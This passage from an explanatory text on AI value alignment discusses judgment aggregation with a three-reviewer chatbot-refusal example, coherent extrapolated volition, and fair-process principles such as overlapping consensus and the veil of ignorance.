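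Moving from preferences to norms changes what people vote on, but they still have to vote. It is an improvement in some ways, because people can debate a norm, and one norm covers many answers that nobody has time to compare. Edelman and colleagues make a similar point about free speech. If one group says that it helps people find the truth and another says that some speech threatens people's safety, they can argue about their reasons, which they couldn't do if all they had were two opposed rankings. Edelman and colleagues want richer models of value that would record such reasons, but acknowledge that these are still mostly theoretical.

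### When the reasons and the verdict disagree

Groups that vote on reasons must also decide how those reasons apply. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that a general principle doesn't determine what to do in each case, so somebody must judge how it applies. *Judgment aggregation* is the study of how to combine such judgments when they are logically connected.

Suppose a chatbot should refuse a request if the content is dangerous and the requester has no legitimate need for it, and should otherwise help. Three reviewers accept this rule and consider one request.

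| | Is the content dangerous? | Is there no legitimate need? | Should the chatbot refuse? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each reviewer is consistent, the majority's judgements are inconsistent. Two of the three think the content is dangerous and two think the requester has no legitimate need, yet two think the chatbot should help.

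The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose at least two people judge two independent conditions and whether both hold. No rule for combining their judgements satisfies all of the following:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual judgements.
- It gives a complete and consistent set of collective judgements.
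- It treats everyone alike (anonymity).
- It decides each statement only from people's judgements on that statement, and in the same way for every statement (*systematicity*).

The example of the three reviewers shows why. Given the last two requirements, only the number of people who accept a statement can matter. If the group accepts any statement that two reviewers accept, it holds that the content is dangerous, that there is no legitimate need, and that the chatbot shouldn't refuse, which contradicts the rule. If two aren't enough, the group must side with the lone dissenter every time, because it has to accept either a statement or its denial. It would then refuse, as only Reviewer 1 wants, while denying that the content is dangerous, as only Reviewer 3 does, which also contradicts the rule.

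The theorem resembles Arrow's, and systematicity plays a role similar to that of his independence condition. Systematicity is also the natural condition to give up. In a *premise-based* procedure, the reviewers vote on the two conditions and the rule determines the verdict, so the chatbot refuses. In a *conclusion-based* procedure, they vote only on the verdict, so the chatbot helps.

Which procedure makes fewer mistakes depends on the case. Suppose each reviewer is right about each condition 70% of the time, independently of the others. If the content is dangerous and the requester has no legitimate need, the premise-based procedure correctly refuses 61% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure only 49%. But if the content is dangerous and the requester has a legitimate need, the premise-based procedure wrongly refuses 17% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 11%. A developer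 who worries more about giving dangerous help than about refusing needlessly therefore has some reason to have reviewers vote on each condition separately.

Premise-based voting also produces a reason the chatbot can give the user and a finding reviewers can reuse in later cases. But it invites strategic voting. Reviewer 3 wants the chatbot to help, and can get that result by pretending to believe the requester has a legitimate need.

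Training on comparisons is closer to the conclusion-based procedure. If raters say only whether they prefer the refusal or the helpful answer, the data from these three favours helping and doesn't record that most of them thought the content dangerous. Written principles are closer to the premise-based procedure, because a model that follows them has to judge the conditions first. The same three people could therefore produce a chatbot that helps or one that refuses, depending on which method the developer uses.

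### What people would want if they knew more

Another response to the faults of preferences is to correct them before combining them. Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought better, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. It would act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

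Unlike a vote on present views, this would remove preferences that rest on mistakes. For example, someone might oppose frank answers about assisted dying only because they believe such answers cause suicides, and would change their mind if that turned out to be false. It would also leave room for moral progress. A system that adopted majority opinion when most people accepted slavery would have made that acceptance part of its values. As Edelman and colleagues observe, nothing in a list of preferences distinguishes the later rejection of slavery from any other change in taste.

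Yudkowsky would also consider how strong and clear a preference is. In a passage that Baum quotes, he suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a "minor, muddled preference" held by 60%. Other supporters hope that careful reflection would remove the contradictions within each person's views.

The main objection is that there are many ways to idealise a person, and they may produce different values. Yudkowsky wants people's extrapolated selves to develop together, because he thinks company encourages niceness. Baum replies that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and that philosophers working largely alone have produced much of the best moral thought. A religious nurse who is unsure about assisted dying might oppose it after years of discussion with her congregation, support it after years of discussion with her patients,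 or reach a third view after years of reading alone. Each of these views has some claim to be what she would want on reflection.

Even "better informed" is hard to define without a value judgement. Edelman and colleagues point out that nothing in a person's preferences determines what counts as full information. Should the nurse's extrapolated self watch films of painful deaths? She might learn something from them that she couldn't learn from statistics, or they might just overwhelm her.

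More reflection might also make some views worse. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded through reasoning that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum thinks Benatar's earlier views were probably better. Someone who agrees with Benatar would say reflection worked as it should, so the example mainly shows that people need some other standard to judge whether an idealisation has succeeded.

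Requiring agreement makes CEV safer, because the system wouldn't act on one person's strange conclusion. But if people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the system may have little to act on unless it has a rule for aggregating them. Some theorists expect sufficiently intelligent minds to converge on the same values, but Baum warns that designers can't assume this.

People also have no way to check the result. If a system told the nurse that a wiser version of her would support assisted dying, she couldn't tell whether the extrapolation was correct or biased. A developer can use a modest version of the idea now by giving participants balanced information and time to discuss it before they vote. It could also have different authors brief different groups. If the groups reach the same view, that is some evidence that the view doesn't depend on a particular briefing.

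### Principles that opponents could accept

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) look for fair principles that people with different values could accept, rather than for anyone's true values. They reject two popular goals for AI, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". Neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties, and in their view neither has the right kind of justification. For example, a landlord who asks a chatbot to draft an eviction letter wants help, the tenant has an interest in fair treatment, and the developer has its own rules. Telling the chatbot to be helpful and harmless doesn't settle how far it should go in helping the landlord.

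Gabriel and Keeling hold that fair processes produce the right principles, since a developer can then justify them publicly to people who disagree about morality. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly favours principles that result from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse. It adds that these principles may vary somewhat with local customs and a system's purpose.

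What would a fair process look like? Google DeepMind (2020) lists three candidates: an overlapping consensus, a veil of ignorance and social choice.

An *overlapping consensus* consists of principles that people accept for different reasons. Google DeepMind considers human rights a promising basis for one, because they have wide international support and people have justified them from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But people can share a principle and still disagree about what it requires. For example, supporters of assisted dying appeal to a patient's right to make private decisions, while opponents appeal to the right to life. Human rights are probably more useful for ruling out abuses that nearly everyone condemns than for settling disputes like this one.

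Behind a *veil of ignorance*, people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Someone choosing a policy on assisted dying wouldn't know whether they were terminally ill, disabled or deeply religious. This keeps people from favouring themselves, but it doesn't lead everyone to the same principle. Harsanyi thought a rational person would assume an equal chance of being anyone, and so would give everyone's utility equal weight in a sum. Rawls thought such a person would protect whoever ended up worst off.

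The third process, social choice, raises all the questions about voting rules again, so fair principles are less of an alternative to social choice than they first appear. But they do change the question voters answer from "What do you want?" to "What could you accept, given that others disagree?", which people may well answer more generously.

A process can also be fair without persuading the people who lose. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitution-style training all fall short where reasonable people disagree about morality, because none of them gives good enough grounds for believing a controversial answer is correct, or enough political legitimacy to impose it anyway. Gabriel and Franklin suggest in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* that impartial deliberation could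 both identify principles and guide an AI system's own moral reasoning. But if a system only simulated this deliberation, its legitimacy would be doubtful, because nobody would actually have agreed to anything.

### Does social choice spare designers ethical judgement?

Baum's answer is no, because designers must still decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Kevin Baum (a different author) and Marija Slavkovik reach a similar conclusion in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025). They argue that combining people's views moves moral judgement elsewhere, often out of sight, rather than replacing it. In the example of the three reviewers, a developer may see the choice between voting on conditions and voting on verdicts as a detail of data collection, but that choice decides whether the chatbot helps.

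Seth Baum thinks this weakens the case for social choice and strengthens the case for building in a fixed ethical view. It does seem to weaken the case for social choice, at least for anyone who hoped to avoid ethics altogether. But it's less clear that it strengthens the case for a fixed view, which requires many of the same decisions, as Baum explains. A designer who builds in utilitarianism must decide whether the welfare of future generations counts, and whether a million copies of an AI count a million times. If both approaches need the same ethical judgements, the need for them isn't a reason to prefer either approach.

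The two approaches also give the designer different amounts of control. A designer who builds in a fixed view on assisted dying decides the matter for every user. One who instead chooses an electorate, a question and a voting rule influences the answer, but can't dictate it if they commit to those choices before anyone votes. This limits their power even though the choice of rule can change the result, as it did when three common rules picked three different winners from the same 100 ballots.

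The case for abandoning social choice would be stronger if developers could get any result they wanted through choices that all looked reasonable. A developer can test this by repeating the aggregation with several defensible electorates, question wordings and voting rules. If the chatbot's policy stays the same, the developer's own views had little effect on it. If the policy changes, choosing among these options is an ethical decision, which the developer should defend as its own instead of attributing it to the public.
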